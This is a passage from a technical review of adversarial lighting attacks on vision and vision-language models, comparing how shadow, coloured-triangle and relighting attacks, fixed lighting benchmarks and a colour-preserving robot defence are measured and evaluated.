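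On question answering, MSLA lowered every model's score by 11 to 24 points more than the rainy-day attack did. Part of ITA's effect required no search, since randomly placed lamps alone lowered the six models' scores by 3 to 15 points. The papers print scores with two decimals, but all of them are whole percentages, which would fit a test with only 100 questions. If so, a score of 48% could be off by about ten points in either direction.

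The captioning results don't support the claim about size either. Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both write that the larger LLaVA models lose less on captions, but LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, lost slightly more than the 3.4-billion-parameter BLIP-2 under both ITA and MSLA. Under the rainy-day attack, LLaVA-1.6 lost more than either of the two smallest models.

The lowest question-answering scores under MSLA are suspiciously low. OpenFlamingo answered only 3% of the questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues' examples include a yes-or-no question about a pizza. A model that always answered "yes" would get some questions like this right, so if they are common in the test, 3% is worse than blind guessing. The model may have stopped giving usable answers, or the test may contain few yes-or-no questions. Publishing the questions and the model's answers would show which explanation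 is correct.

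## Why changes of different shape are hard to compare

The attacks in the CLIP test change pictures in ways that have no common unit. A fair ranking would compare attacks of equal size, but the available measures of size give conflicting results.

### Three changes and three norms

Take the lightness channel of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that all 50,176 values start at 0.6. Three invented attacks change it:

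- A shadow covers 10% of the pixels and multiplies their lightness by 0.43, the usual coefficient in the shadow attack. Each value falls by 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.342.
- A spot of light with a radius of 20 pixels adds 0.35 to each pixel it covers.
- Relighting changes every pixel by 0.12.

When n pixels all change by the same amount c, the L2 norm is c × √n.

| Change | L0 (pixels changed) | L-infinity (largest change) | L2 |
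|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 5,018 | 0.342 | 24.2 |
| Spot of light | 1,257 | 0.35 | 12.4 |
| Relighting | 50,176 | 0.12 | 26.9 |

The spot is the largest change and relighting the smallest under L-infinity, but the order is reversed under L0 and L2. The L2 order is sensitive to small changes in strength, since relighting by 0.10 instead of 0.12 would have a norm of 22.4 and rank below the shadow.

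Setting one limit for all three attacks doesn't make them comparable, because every norm restricts some shapes of change more than others. An L-infinity limit of 0.12 would allow the relighting in full but only a faint shadow, with a coefficient of 0.8. An L2 limit of 12.4 would allow the spot in full but cut the relighting to 0.055 per pixel.

Norms also don't measure how the changes are arranged. Brightening every pixel by 0.12 looks like a longer exposure, while brightening a random half of the pixels by 0.12 and darkening the rest by the same amount covers the picture in heavy grain. Each of the three norms has the same value for both changes.

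Even attacks that share a shape and a limit can differ in visibility. In a test reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 pictures from four pixel-noise attacks, all with the same L-infinity limit, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of one attack's pictures, 54% of another's and about 30% of each of the other two. Because all 40 pictures were altered and everyone had to pick half, these figures show the attacks' relative visibility, not how often people would detect them.

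A norm is more useful for comparing different strengths of one attack. In a second test from the same work, where half the pictures were clean, people flagged 42% of one attack's pictures at a limit of 16 and 27% at a limit of 8.

### Counting free parameters

Attacks could also be compared by the number of settings the search can adjust. One way to picture the difference is to allow ten levels for each setting and count the combinations.

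| Attack | Free parameters | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 3 | 1,000 |
| Shadow | 6 | 1 million |
| MSLA | 9 | 1 billion |
| ITA, three lamps | 12 | 1 trillion |

ITA's lamps are interchangeable, so only about a sixth of its combinations produce different lighting. Even counting only those, ITA's full query budget would cover just a few hundred-millionths of them, while the 120 queries recommended for the natural light attack could cover 12% of that attack's grid.

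These counts describe how hard it is to search thoroughly, but they are a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do, because a single brightness setting can turn a picture black. The permitted range of each setting also matters. MSLA's three colour values let its triangle act as either a shadow or a light, while ITA's lamps can vary only between half and full intensity.

An attack with more parameters is guaranteed a stronger best case only if it can also make every change the other attack can, as ellipses include circles. The shadow attack cannot reproduce ITA's soft lamps, and ITA cannot draw a hard-edged triangle, so we cannot tell from their parameter counts which has the more harmful best case.

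### Did the light change, or the object?

The attacks also differ in their renderer, the procedure that turns the settings into a picture. ITA's renderer, IC-Light, can change the object along with the light, while the formulas for shadows and coloured triangles change only the pixels inside the shape.

The teams that use IC-Light acknowledge part of this problem. Liu and colleagues added their perceptual penalty to limit "uncontrollable effects from the diffusion model's randomness", such as overexposure. IC-Light's two default modes take their lighting from text or a background picture. Yang and colleagues found that both modes change the content of a photograph, especially behind the object, so they use a plain image of light instead. They write that the results then differ only in illumination.

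The missing control, a redraw under neutral light, would split ITA's effect into three parts:

total loss = (clean − neutral redraw) + (neutral redraw − random lamps) + (random lamps − ITA)

Each term is a difference in accuracy. The first measures the damage from redrawing, the second measures the effect of ordinary changes in light, and the third measures what the search adds. For OpenCLIP, the total is 51 points and the third term is 25. The first two terms account for the other 26 points, but their separate shares can't be determined without a neutral redraw.

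The results for random lamps suggest that IC-Light usually keeps the object recognisable. Random lamps do not depend on the target model, so all four models should have received similar pictures. EVA-CLIP lost only 5 points on them, while OpenCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP each lost 26. If IC-Light had often destroyed the object, EVA-CLIP should have failed more often. IC-Light may still have altered textures or small details that the other models rely on.

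Hu and colleagues' rainy-day attack, without its multi-scale raindrops, offers a rough comparison with ITA because it multiplies light into the pixels instead of redrawing the scene. EVA-CLIP lost 13 points under this attack and 14 under ITA, while OpenCLIP lost 12 and 51. Random redraws harmed EVA-CLIP the least and OpenCLIP among the most, so these results are what one would expect if redrawing caused part of ITA's effect. The evidence is weak, because there are only four models and the two attacks used different searches.

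ITA's search can pick the most damaging of up to 4,000 redraws of a photograph, so one neutral redraw would not be a sufficient control. The control should get the same number of attempts, with neutral light and fresh random noise each time. If it fooled the classifier as often as ITA does, the attack's success would not depend on the lamps.

Two other checks would take less work. People could label the finished pictures, which would reveal any objects that had become unrecognisable. Researchers could also multiply the light from ITA's lamp settings into the original photograph. Any errors that remained could not come from the redraw, but errors that disappeared would be harder to interpret, because multiplication also removes realistic effects such as cast shadows.

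### GPT-4o's naturalness scores

If the attacks cannot be compared by the size of the change, they might be compared by how natural the result looks. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade pictures on a four-point scale for visual naturalness, physical consistency and how likely the picture is to be adversarial. Clean photographs scored 3.65.

| Change | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
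|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relighting | 2.56 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| Natural light attack | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| ITA | 2.11 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| Shadow attack | 2.11 | 1.91 | 2.03 | 1.78 |

All the altered pictures scored far below the clean ones. Averaged over the four models, ITA scored 2.15, the natural light attack 2.17 and the shadow attack 1.96. Liu and colleagues write that their examples look more natural than those of the earlier attacks, but the scores support this only for the shadow attack, which ties with ITA on OpenCLIP.

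The scores for random relighting show how unreliable such small gaps are. Nobody tuned these pictures to any model, so the four scores should be nearly equal, yet they range from 2.24 to 2.56. That spread of 0.32 is larger than the average gap between any two of the attacks. Liu and colleagues may have graded a different selection of pictures for each model, or GPT-4o may have graded inconsistently.

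The scores also weaken the case for a simple trade-off between naturalness and attack success. Liu and colleagues observe that naturalness generally falls as accuracy falls. That pattern fits the comparison between ITA and random lamps, but not between different attacks. The natural light attack caused no measured loss of accuracy on OpenAI's CLIP, while ITA lowered its accuracy by 42 points, yet the natural light attack's pictures scored lower for naturalness.

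### How well do automatic scores match human judgement?

Fazlija and colleagues give the best evidence on using models as judges, although none of the six attacks they tested changes shadows or lamps. People and GPT-4o rated pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The table also includes a combined score from eight automatic measures, where a higher score should mean a more realistic picture.

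| Attack | Method | Success rate | Human rating | GPT-4o rating | Combined automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.50 | 17 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | −0.91 | 21 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | −0.63 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | −1.51 | 21 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | −1.41 | 19 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | −1.50 | 31 |

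NCF, which recolours parts of the scene, produced the images that looked least real to people, but it had the best automatic score. It also had by far the highest success rate, so ranking the attacks by success alone would put it first.

GPT-4o's ratings matched people's more closely, but its errors varied by attack. It negatively rated 89% to 95% of the pictures from the colour attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP, both of which use diffusion models. ITA also uses diffusion, while the shadow and natural-light attacks do not, so GPT-4o's scores may be too favourable to ITA in comparison with them. DiffAttack is a counterexample, because it uses diffusion and GPT-4o negatively rated 89% of its pictures.

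LPIPS, which ITA penalises during its search, measures how much an altered picture differs from the original, so a realistic change from noon to dusk can score worse than a small, implausible patch. Any measure that needs the original has this problem. Of these measures, TOPIQ agreed best with people in Fazlija and colleagues' tests, but its correlation with their ratings of individual pictures was rarely above 0.3, and was close to zero for three of the attacks.

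NIQE scores a picture without needing the original. It compares local patterns of brightness with those typical of photographs, so it is sensitive to noise and exaggerated edges. In Yang and colleagues' captioning tests, EdgeFool's sharpened pictures scored 20.0 and the clean ones 9.5, where a lower score means a more natural picture. But pictures from SemanticAdv, which shifts hue and saturation, scored as more natural than clean photographs in all six tests on COCO and Flickr30K. In a separate study, people rated SemanticAdv's pictures at −1.06, or "probably modified". Although the two studies used different photographs and target models, NIQE appears not to register colour changes that people notice.

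Human ratings of a picture also depend on the other pictures shown with it. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, real photographs averaged 1.03 when mixed with NCF's pictures but 0.59 when mixed with AdvPP's. Participants seem to have become more suspicious of all the pictures when the altered ones were subtle. Ratings from separate studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the question and the scale are the same.

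### Success at different strengths

One remedy is to test each attack at many strengths and plot the results as a curve. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, show why testing at a single strength can be misleading. They trained a classifier to resist changes with a small L2 norm, then attacked it by warping the picture like rubber. The classifier seemed to resist mild warping well, but stronger warping showed that its robustness had not carried over.

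Most lighting attacks have an obvious strength setting. For shadows it is the coefficient k, and Zhong and colleagues measured success at several values. For MSLA it is the patch's opacity or size. The COCO comparison includes only one strength for each attack.

Curves work well for comparing models. If one classifier is more accurate than another at every value of k, it is more robust to that kind of shadow. If the curves cross, which classifier is more robust depends on how dark the shadows are. Comparing attacks is harder because the horizontal axes measure different things. For example, no value of k corresponds to an opacity of 0.5.

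### Matching what people notice

Human detection could provide a common scale for comparing attacks. Researchers would show people pictures altered by each attack at several strengths, find the strength at which viewers flag, say, 40% of the pictures as altered, and compare the classifier's accuracy at those strengths.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a design that could produce such curves for pixel noise. Each of its 330 survey participants saw ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four with increasing noise. A lighting study could replace the noise levels with shadow coefficients or lamp intensities, but it should avoid showing anyone the same scene five times, since people can spot a change more easily after seeing other versions.

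Matching also needs the right statistical test. A study that finds no difference in how often people notice two attacks may have been too small to detect one. Fazlija and colleagues instead use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the true difference in average rating lies within a set margin, here 0.2 points. They compare altered pictures with real ones, but the same test could compare two attacks.

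The cost is moderate. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study of one attack with 50 valid participants costs about £215. Testing four attacks at five strengths would take 20 such studies and cost about £4,300, or about £17,200 if each of the four CLIP models had its own set of pictures. Mixing attacks within a session would reduce the cost and let participants rate them in the same context.

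Deciding what to ask the people judging the images is harder. "Has this picture been modified?" works for digital edits, but for a photograph of a real shadow on a real sign the correct answer is no, however odd the shadow looks. People might also flag a real night photograph as modified because the rest of the collection shows scenes in daylight. Fazlija and colleagues deliberately define realism relative to the source collection, which is sensible for detecting edits but would penalise real but rare lighting. A lighting study could include real photographs taken in unusual light and ask whether the scene looks physically possible.

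### Matching the search

Giving every attack the same query budget would remove one of the largest differences between the published tests, but the searches would still not be equally thorough. An attack with three settings can be explored much better in 120 queries than one with twelve settings. Reporting each attack's success at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries would show whether the ranking depends on the budget.

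The attacks should also use the same search method. According to Liu and colleagues, CMA-ES performs particularly well on problems with 3 to 300 variables, which covers all four attacks in the parameter table above. One team could run every attack with both CMA-ES and a random search, giving each the same number of queries. If shadows still did badly on COCO under both, poor tuning would be a less likely explanation.

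However, ITA takes longer per query than MSLA. Each ITA candidate takes about 0.6 seconds because IC-Light has to redraw the photograph, while MSLA only fills in a triangle, which takes almost no time. If both attacks were given equal computing time instead of equal queries, MSLA would get many more attempts. The fairer limit depends on whether the tester pays for access to the model or for the computer that makes the pictures.

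### Calibrating with trained classifiers

Kang and colleagues proposed matching attacks by how hard they are to defend against. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, relies on adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For a given attack and strength, this is the best accuracy a classifier reaches under the attack after training on pictures from that same attack. A low ATA means that even targeted training helps little. A model's score against attack A is then

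UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the ATA values at those strengths)

Suppose a model averages 40% accuracy under shadows and 30% under relighting, while specially trained classifiers reach 80% and 40%. The model's scores, which are its accuracy as a percentage of the trained classifiers' accuracy, are 50 for shadows and 75 for relighting. It makes more errors under relighting but comes closer there to the accuracy that training can achieve.

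To choose the six strengths for an attack, Kang and colleagues start with a range of candidates. The weakest is roughly the strongest version of the attack that keeps a trained classifier's accuracy within 3 points of the 87% on clean pictures. The strongest pushes accuracy below 25% or starts to confuse people. Between these limits, each candidate is twice as strong as the one before. They then pick the six strengths whose ATA values best match those of the L-infinity attack, so that the different attacks cover a similar range of difficulty.

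The benchmark showed that testing with only one attack can hide a loss of robustness to others. When Kang and colleagues raised the limit on the L-infinity changes used in training from 4 to 16, the classifiers' score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but their average score over six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training on L2 changes gave better averages and helped against all six except simulated fog.

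Applying this method to ITA would take a lot of computing time. Kang and colleagues used ten-step attacks for most of their training and passed over the ImageNet data 90 times. Ten IC-Light redraws take about six seconds, so 90 passes over 100,000 photographs would occupy one graphics card for about 625 days for each training strength, and the method needs several.

Calibration also measures how hard a change is to train against, not how visible or likely it is. Lighting that is common and harmful but easy to train against would count as a weak attack. The existing retraining results for shadows on road signs cannot serve as ATA values, because Zhong and colleagues trained on random shadows rather than shadows found by a search.

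In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the calibrated score with plain average accuracy over eight attacks. They report results at three strengths and focus on the middle one, where they used a human study to check that the pictures kept their meaning. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against several attacks, notes that the group had designed 18 attacks but used only eight, at three strengths, to keep testing on ImageNet practical.

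The benchmark excludes attacks that depend on generative models, on the grounds that they are often unstable and hard to limit. This would rule out ITA and LightD. One of the benchmark's eight attacks, Kaleidoscope, resembles MSLA because it overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours. Lighting attacks based on formulas could therefore be easier to add to such a benchmark than those based on diffusion.

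### Averages and worst cases

A plain average can hide large differences between models. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, averaged 27.7% accuracy over the eight attacks, and a vision transformer trained against L-infinity changes averaged 25.8%. Under Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured patches, DINOv2 was 46.2% accurate and the other model 8.1%. Under an attack on the JPEG encoding, DINOv2 was 14.3% accurate and the other model 52.6%. Someone worried about coloured patches should therefore prefer DINOv2.

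Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, reported averages and worst cases separately. They tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. As in ImageNet-UA, they divided each accuracy by that of a network trained specifically against the attack:

score = 100 × accuracy of the model / accuracy of the specially trained network

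The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. A model's worst-case score is its lowest score on any of the 180 combinations of attack and strength. Every model did worse than random guessing on at least one combination. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average. Longer training could raise the average score while lowering the worst-case score.

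The average and the worst case both depend on the tester's choices. Including several similar kinds of triangle would give triangles more weight in the average. The worst case depends only on the most harmful attack and how strong the tester makes it. Dai and colleagues point out that a defender who knows how often each attack occurs can weight the average by those frequencies. For light, this would require data on how often each kind of shadow, glare or lamp appears in real scenes.

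On COCO, whether OpenCLIP or OpenAI's CLIP looks more robust depends on how the attack results are summarized. Both models average 57.6% accuracy over the five searched attacks. Both have their lowest accuracy under MSLA, 29% for OpenCLIP and 11% for OpenAI's CLIP, so OpenCLIP looks much more robust by worst case. Without MSLA, OpenAI's model has the higher average, 69% compared with 65%.

A stricter worst case would count a photograph as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. OpenCLIP would score at most 29% on this measure, its score under MSLA, and could score far lower if the other attacks fool it on photographs it classifies correctly under MSLA. The exact figure can't be calculated from the published totals, but the teams could calculate it from their existing predictions.

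## Tests with fixed lighting changes, and what adversarial search adds

A benchmark with fixed lighting changes gives every model the same altered pictures. It measures average-case robustness, while the attacks aim for the worst case. For one picture and a set of allowed lightings,

average-case score = share of the lightings under which the model is right

worst-case score = 1 if the model is right under all of them, and 0 otherwise

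The tester then averages either score over all the pictures. Suppose 1% of lamp placements fool a model on any given picture. Accuracy would be about 99% in a fixed test with one random placement per picture and 0% under a perfect search, and both figures would be correct.

### Filters, a camera model and real scenes

Three recent benchmarks cover lighting, each produced in a different way. They test vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, so their scores are only loosely comparable with those of the CLIP-style classifiers.

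**Image filters.** *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 kinds of change, from blur to rotation, to pictures from two question sets. Most changes come in three strengths, which makes 133 settings. The lighting changes are filters that adjust brightness, contrast or gamma across the whole picture. Fixed random seeds ensure that every model gets the same pictures.

The strongest darkening multiplies brightness by 0.1. On 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, it lowered the accuracy of nine models by only 1.6 points on average. A mild "glass blur" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3. Without the pictures, accuracy fell by 46.7 points, so the darkening removed about 3% of what the pictures contribute to accuracy.

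(A separate table by Saxena and colleagues lists a 3.99-point drop from darkening for the Qwen models. This conflicts with another of their tables, in which only 2.5% to 4.0% of these models' answers turned from right to wrong. An accuracy drop can't be larger than that share.)

**A camera model.** Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, darkened 3,911 views of 52 scanned homes and asked about 9,400 questions, such as which room the picture shows or what colour an object is. Photographers measure exposure in stops (EV), each of which halves the light:

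new light = 2^(−ΔEV) × old light

The five levels use drops of 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops, which leave between 25% and 0.2% of the light. The program also simulates sensor noise, including the random arrival of photons and errors in the electronics. Park and colleagues compared the results with real pairs of bright and dark photographs. The simulated noise matched the real noise more closely than darkening alone did, with a divergence of 3.3, compared with 14.8 for darkening alone.

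Every model lost accuracy as the light dimmed. At the two darkest levels, some scored around 30% to 35%, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. At the darkest level, one model answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, although black was correct for only 15%.

These results contrast sharply with those of the filter benchmark, even though the darkness is nearly the same. If the filter multiplies stored pixel values, as such filters usually do, a factor of 0.1 leaves about 0.6% of the light, compared with 0.55% at the fourth level of the camera model. Noise probably explains part of the difference, since the models did worse with noise than with darkening alone. The questions, pictures and models also differ between the two tests.

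A further test used open-ended questions about scenes in homes. Both GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and people answered them.

| Light left | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| 6.3% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| 0.55% | 66.8% | 50.7% |

In the darkest pictures, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than people. A program can still distinguish a pixel value of 5 from one of 15 when both look black on a screen. Robustness tests usually assume that people can still recognise the object easily, which is no longer true in lighting this dark.

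*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,183 examples of scenes that might be hard for a robot to interpret, 1,753 of them because of the light. Many are real photographs, but 2,596 were edited by image generators. As with IC-Light's redraws, these edits may have changed the object along with the light, although people checked every edit. The averages below cover 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1.

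| Lighting problem | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene too bright | 364 | 46% |
| Part of the scene too bright | 575 | 63% |
| Whole scene too dark | 521 | 45% |
| Part of the scene too dark | 319 | 49% |

The average over the whole benchmark, which also covers clutter, reflective materials and odd viewpoints, is 46%, so lighting doesn't stand out as unusually hard. But the table doesn't show how much the lighting hurt performance, because it has no scores for the same scenes in ordinary light.

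Wu and colleagues give scores before and after editing for part of the benchmark, combining all types of difficulty. Qwen3.6 fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, and InternVL3.5 from 10.0% to 9.9%. InternVL3.5's smaller drop does not show that it was more robust, because it had few correct answers to lose.

### What a fixed test can and cannot find

The main advantage of a fixed test is that researchers can repeat it exactly. Any difference between two models' scores therefore comes from the models, which can be compared picture by picture. A fixed test also needs only one query per picture and setting.

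A fixed test can also estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, but only if its mix of lighting matches what the model will encounter. None of the three benchmarks tries to do this. Saxena and colleagues give mild and extreme darkening equal weight, and Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult scenes. Their scores estimate how often models fail in a given kind of light but do not measure how often that light occurs.

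The main gap in fixed tests is rare combinations of changes. The filter benchmark applies one change at a time, so it would miss a model's failure on images that are both dark and rainy if the model handles each condition alone. Testing every pair of the benchmark's 42 graded changes at every strength would take 7,749 settings instead of 126, and would still leave out local lighting changes, such as a shadow that crosses one digit of a road sign. An adversarial search can look for such a shadow without trying every position.

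### Freezing the images found on one model

An adversarial test has no fixed set of pictures, because the search is guided by the attacked model's own scores. ITA will usually choose different lamps for OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP, even on the same photograph. EVA-CLIP may therefore score higher only because the search did worse on it.

Freezing the images found by attacking one model and testing every other model on them makes the test repeatable. The August 2026 tests of newer networks on shadowed signs worked this way. If the saved lightings are within the allowed range, any error another model makes on them also counts as a worst-case error for that model. Its accuracy on the frozen images therefore cannot be lower than its worst-case accuracy, though it may be much higher.

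A frozen set is a fair test only for models that had no part in making it, so the ranking must exclude the attacked model. The other models should also be about equally similar to the attacked one, because networks with the same design or training data often make the same mistakes. The search should continue past the first wrong answer, so that the images fool the original model by more than a slim margin.

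The four CLIP variants would suit this test well, because researchers could compare any two of them on the pictures tuned to the other two. Testing every model on all the pictures tuned to the other three would take 3,600 queries per attack, fewer than ITA may use on one photograph.

Frozen images are a poor test of a defence, because the search can't adapt to it.

### SigLIP and other encoders

The COCO comparison does not include SigLIP, which Google trained to judge whether each picture and text match, or its 2025 successor, SigLIP2. The evidence on both models comes from fixed tests.

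*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested classification on images altered with filters such as shadow, brightness or rain. GPT-4o chose filters to suit each of six uses, including driving and medical imaging. In all six uses, OpenAI's CLIP had a lower average error under these changes than SigLIP or ALIGN, an older Google model.

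That result does not show that CLIP's training makes it more robust, because the test compared a large CLIP model with a base SigLIP model. SigLIP also started from a much lower accuracy in some cases, such as 53% against CLIP's 86% on pictures of food. When Koddenbrock and colleagues counted only the errors that the filters added, SigLIP did better than CLIP on factory products, about equally well on medical images, and far worse on driving and satellite pictures. These averages also include blur, noise and rotation, so they are weak evidence about light alone.

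In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) compared encoders in a simulated robot that has to drive to a named object. They changed the lighting and the camera's viewpoint and measured how often the robot arrived.

| Encoder | Normal conditions | Average under changes | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.5% | 59.3% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP | 77.1% | 71.1% | 64.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 80.5% | 79.0% | 70.9% |

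The robot with SigLIP succeeded more often than the one with CLIP, but the changes affected it more. It lost 6.0 points on average and 12.5 at worst, while the robot with CLIP lost 3.2 and 8.7. SigLIP2 had the smallest average loss, at 1.5 points.

Even SigLIP2's result is only indirect evidence about classification, because a small network turns the encoder's output into steering signals and the robot never compares a picture with a list of labels. That network was trained partly on pictures with altered colours and contrast, and it may correct for some of the encoder's errors or add its own. The robot can also misread one frame and recover in the next, or recognise the chair correctly and still hit a table. A direct test would run the shadow attack, ITA and MSLA on SigLIP2 with the same 300 photographs and 80 labels.

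### How much damage comes from the search?

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested robot arms under both random light settings and settings found by search. They used SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their attack shines one spotlight on the workspace and adjusts its hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle.

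The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next. It needs no gradients and ran for 300 trials. A setting scores higher when the arm fails its task and when the arm strays further from its normal path. Unlike ITA, the search looks for one light that disrupts a whole set of tasks.

The table shows the simulated results alongside ITA's results on CLIP. The first four rows show accuracy, and the last three show the share of tasks completed.

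| Model and test | Normal light | Random light | Searched light | Lost to random light | Added by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, COCO | 97% | 71% | 46% | 26 | 25 |
| MetaCLIP, COCO | 98% | 81% | 64% | 17 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP, COCO | 98% | 93% | 84% | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI CLIP, COCO | 93% | 67% | 51% | 26 | 16 |
| SmolVLA, spatial tasks | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 65.8 | 15.4 |
| SmolVLA, object tasks | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 81.6 | 7.8 |
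| SmolVLA, long tasks | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 36.0 | 22.4 |

Random spotlights caused most of the robot's failures, so a fixed test would have exposed the weakness without a search. For EVA-CLIP, random lamps would have revealed only about a third of the loss. How much a search adds therefore depends on the model as well as the attack.

The robot already failed most of the time, so the search could raise its failure rate only slightly, but it made the failures more severe. On the long tasks, the arm's greatest distance from its normal path averaged 84 cm under light chosen by the search and 37 cm under random light.

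### A defence that taught robots to ignore colour

Watanabe and colleagues first tried an ordinary defence, training on pictures with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hue could shift to any other hue. The defence seemed to work, as the retrained robot completed 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of the three sets of tasks under the searched spotlight, close to its results in normal light.

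A test with grey pictures revealed a drawback of the retraining. The robot had learned to do without colour, which the object tasks rarely required. On these tasks, the original robot's success rate fell from 89.4% in colour to 10.0% in grey, while the retrained robot scored 89.8% in colour and 90.5% in grey.

The researchers then told a real arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball, in 80 trials per condition.

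| Training | Success, normal light | Success, spotlight | Failures due to wrong colour, normal light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added changes | 78.8% | 21.3% | 12% |
| Hue and other properties varied | 48.8% | 37.5% | 90% |
| Hue kept, other properties varied | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0% |

In normal light, the robot trained with varied hues succeeded 39 times and took the wrong ball 37 times, so it was choosing almost at random. Keeping the hue fixed during training, a method called ChromaGuard, preserved the robot's ability to tell the balls apart and made it much more resistant to the spotlight.

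Red and pink objects were harder because they differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard still varies. Success was 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, where every failure involved the wrong colour. A second robot model, π0.5, provides little evidence about the loss of colour, because it completed only 47.5% of the red-and-blue trials even without the added changes, and most of its failures were also due to the wrong colour.

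Watanabe and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the search against the retrained robots. In two of the three simulated sets, the robot trained with varied hues did slightly better under the light found by the search than under random light, which would be odd if the search had targeted that robot. They may instead have reused a spotlight tuned to the original robot. If so, the result measures robustness to a fixed lighting change, not to an attacker who can adapt to the retrained robot.

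### Consequences for classifiers

A classifier trained in the same way could stop using colour without a noticeable drop in its usual scores. When Saxena and colleagues turned the pictures grey, accuracy on MMBench fell by only 3.2 points on average. The problem would probably be hard to detect with the COCO labels too, since a grey zebra is still easy to recognise. The loss would matter for tasks such as reading a traffic light or judging whether fruit is ripe.

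A model can learn to ignore colour even when its image encoder is frozen. SmolVLA's encoder did not change during training, so the later layers must have learned to ignore the colour information it supplied. A new classification layer trained on CLIP's embeddings could do the same.

The risk depends on which properties the training varies. Training with random shadows changes only lightness, so it should harm colour recognition less than training with random hues. It could still make a classifier worse at telling light grey from dark grey. The published tests of defences against shadows and light spots do not measure either loss.

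Coloured lamps change the hue that a camera records, so a classifier trained with hue kept fixed gets no practice with attacks like MSLA's coloured triangles. ChromaGuard did withstand coloured spotlights, but only in a few tasks with one arm. Training also cannot fix every case. Under pure red light, for example, a blue ball and a black one both look nearly black.

Anyone who proposes a lighting defence could check whether the classifier became robust to light by relying less on colour. They could measure its accuracy in normal light, before and after the training, on pairs of labels that differ only in colour, such as a red and a blue ball.
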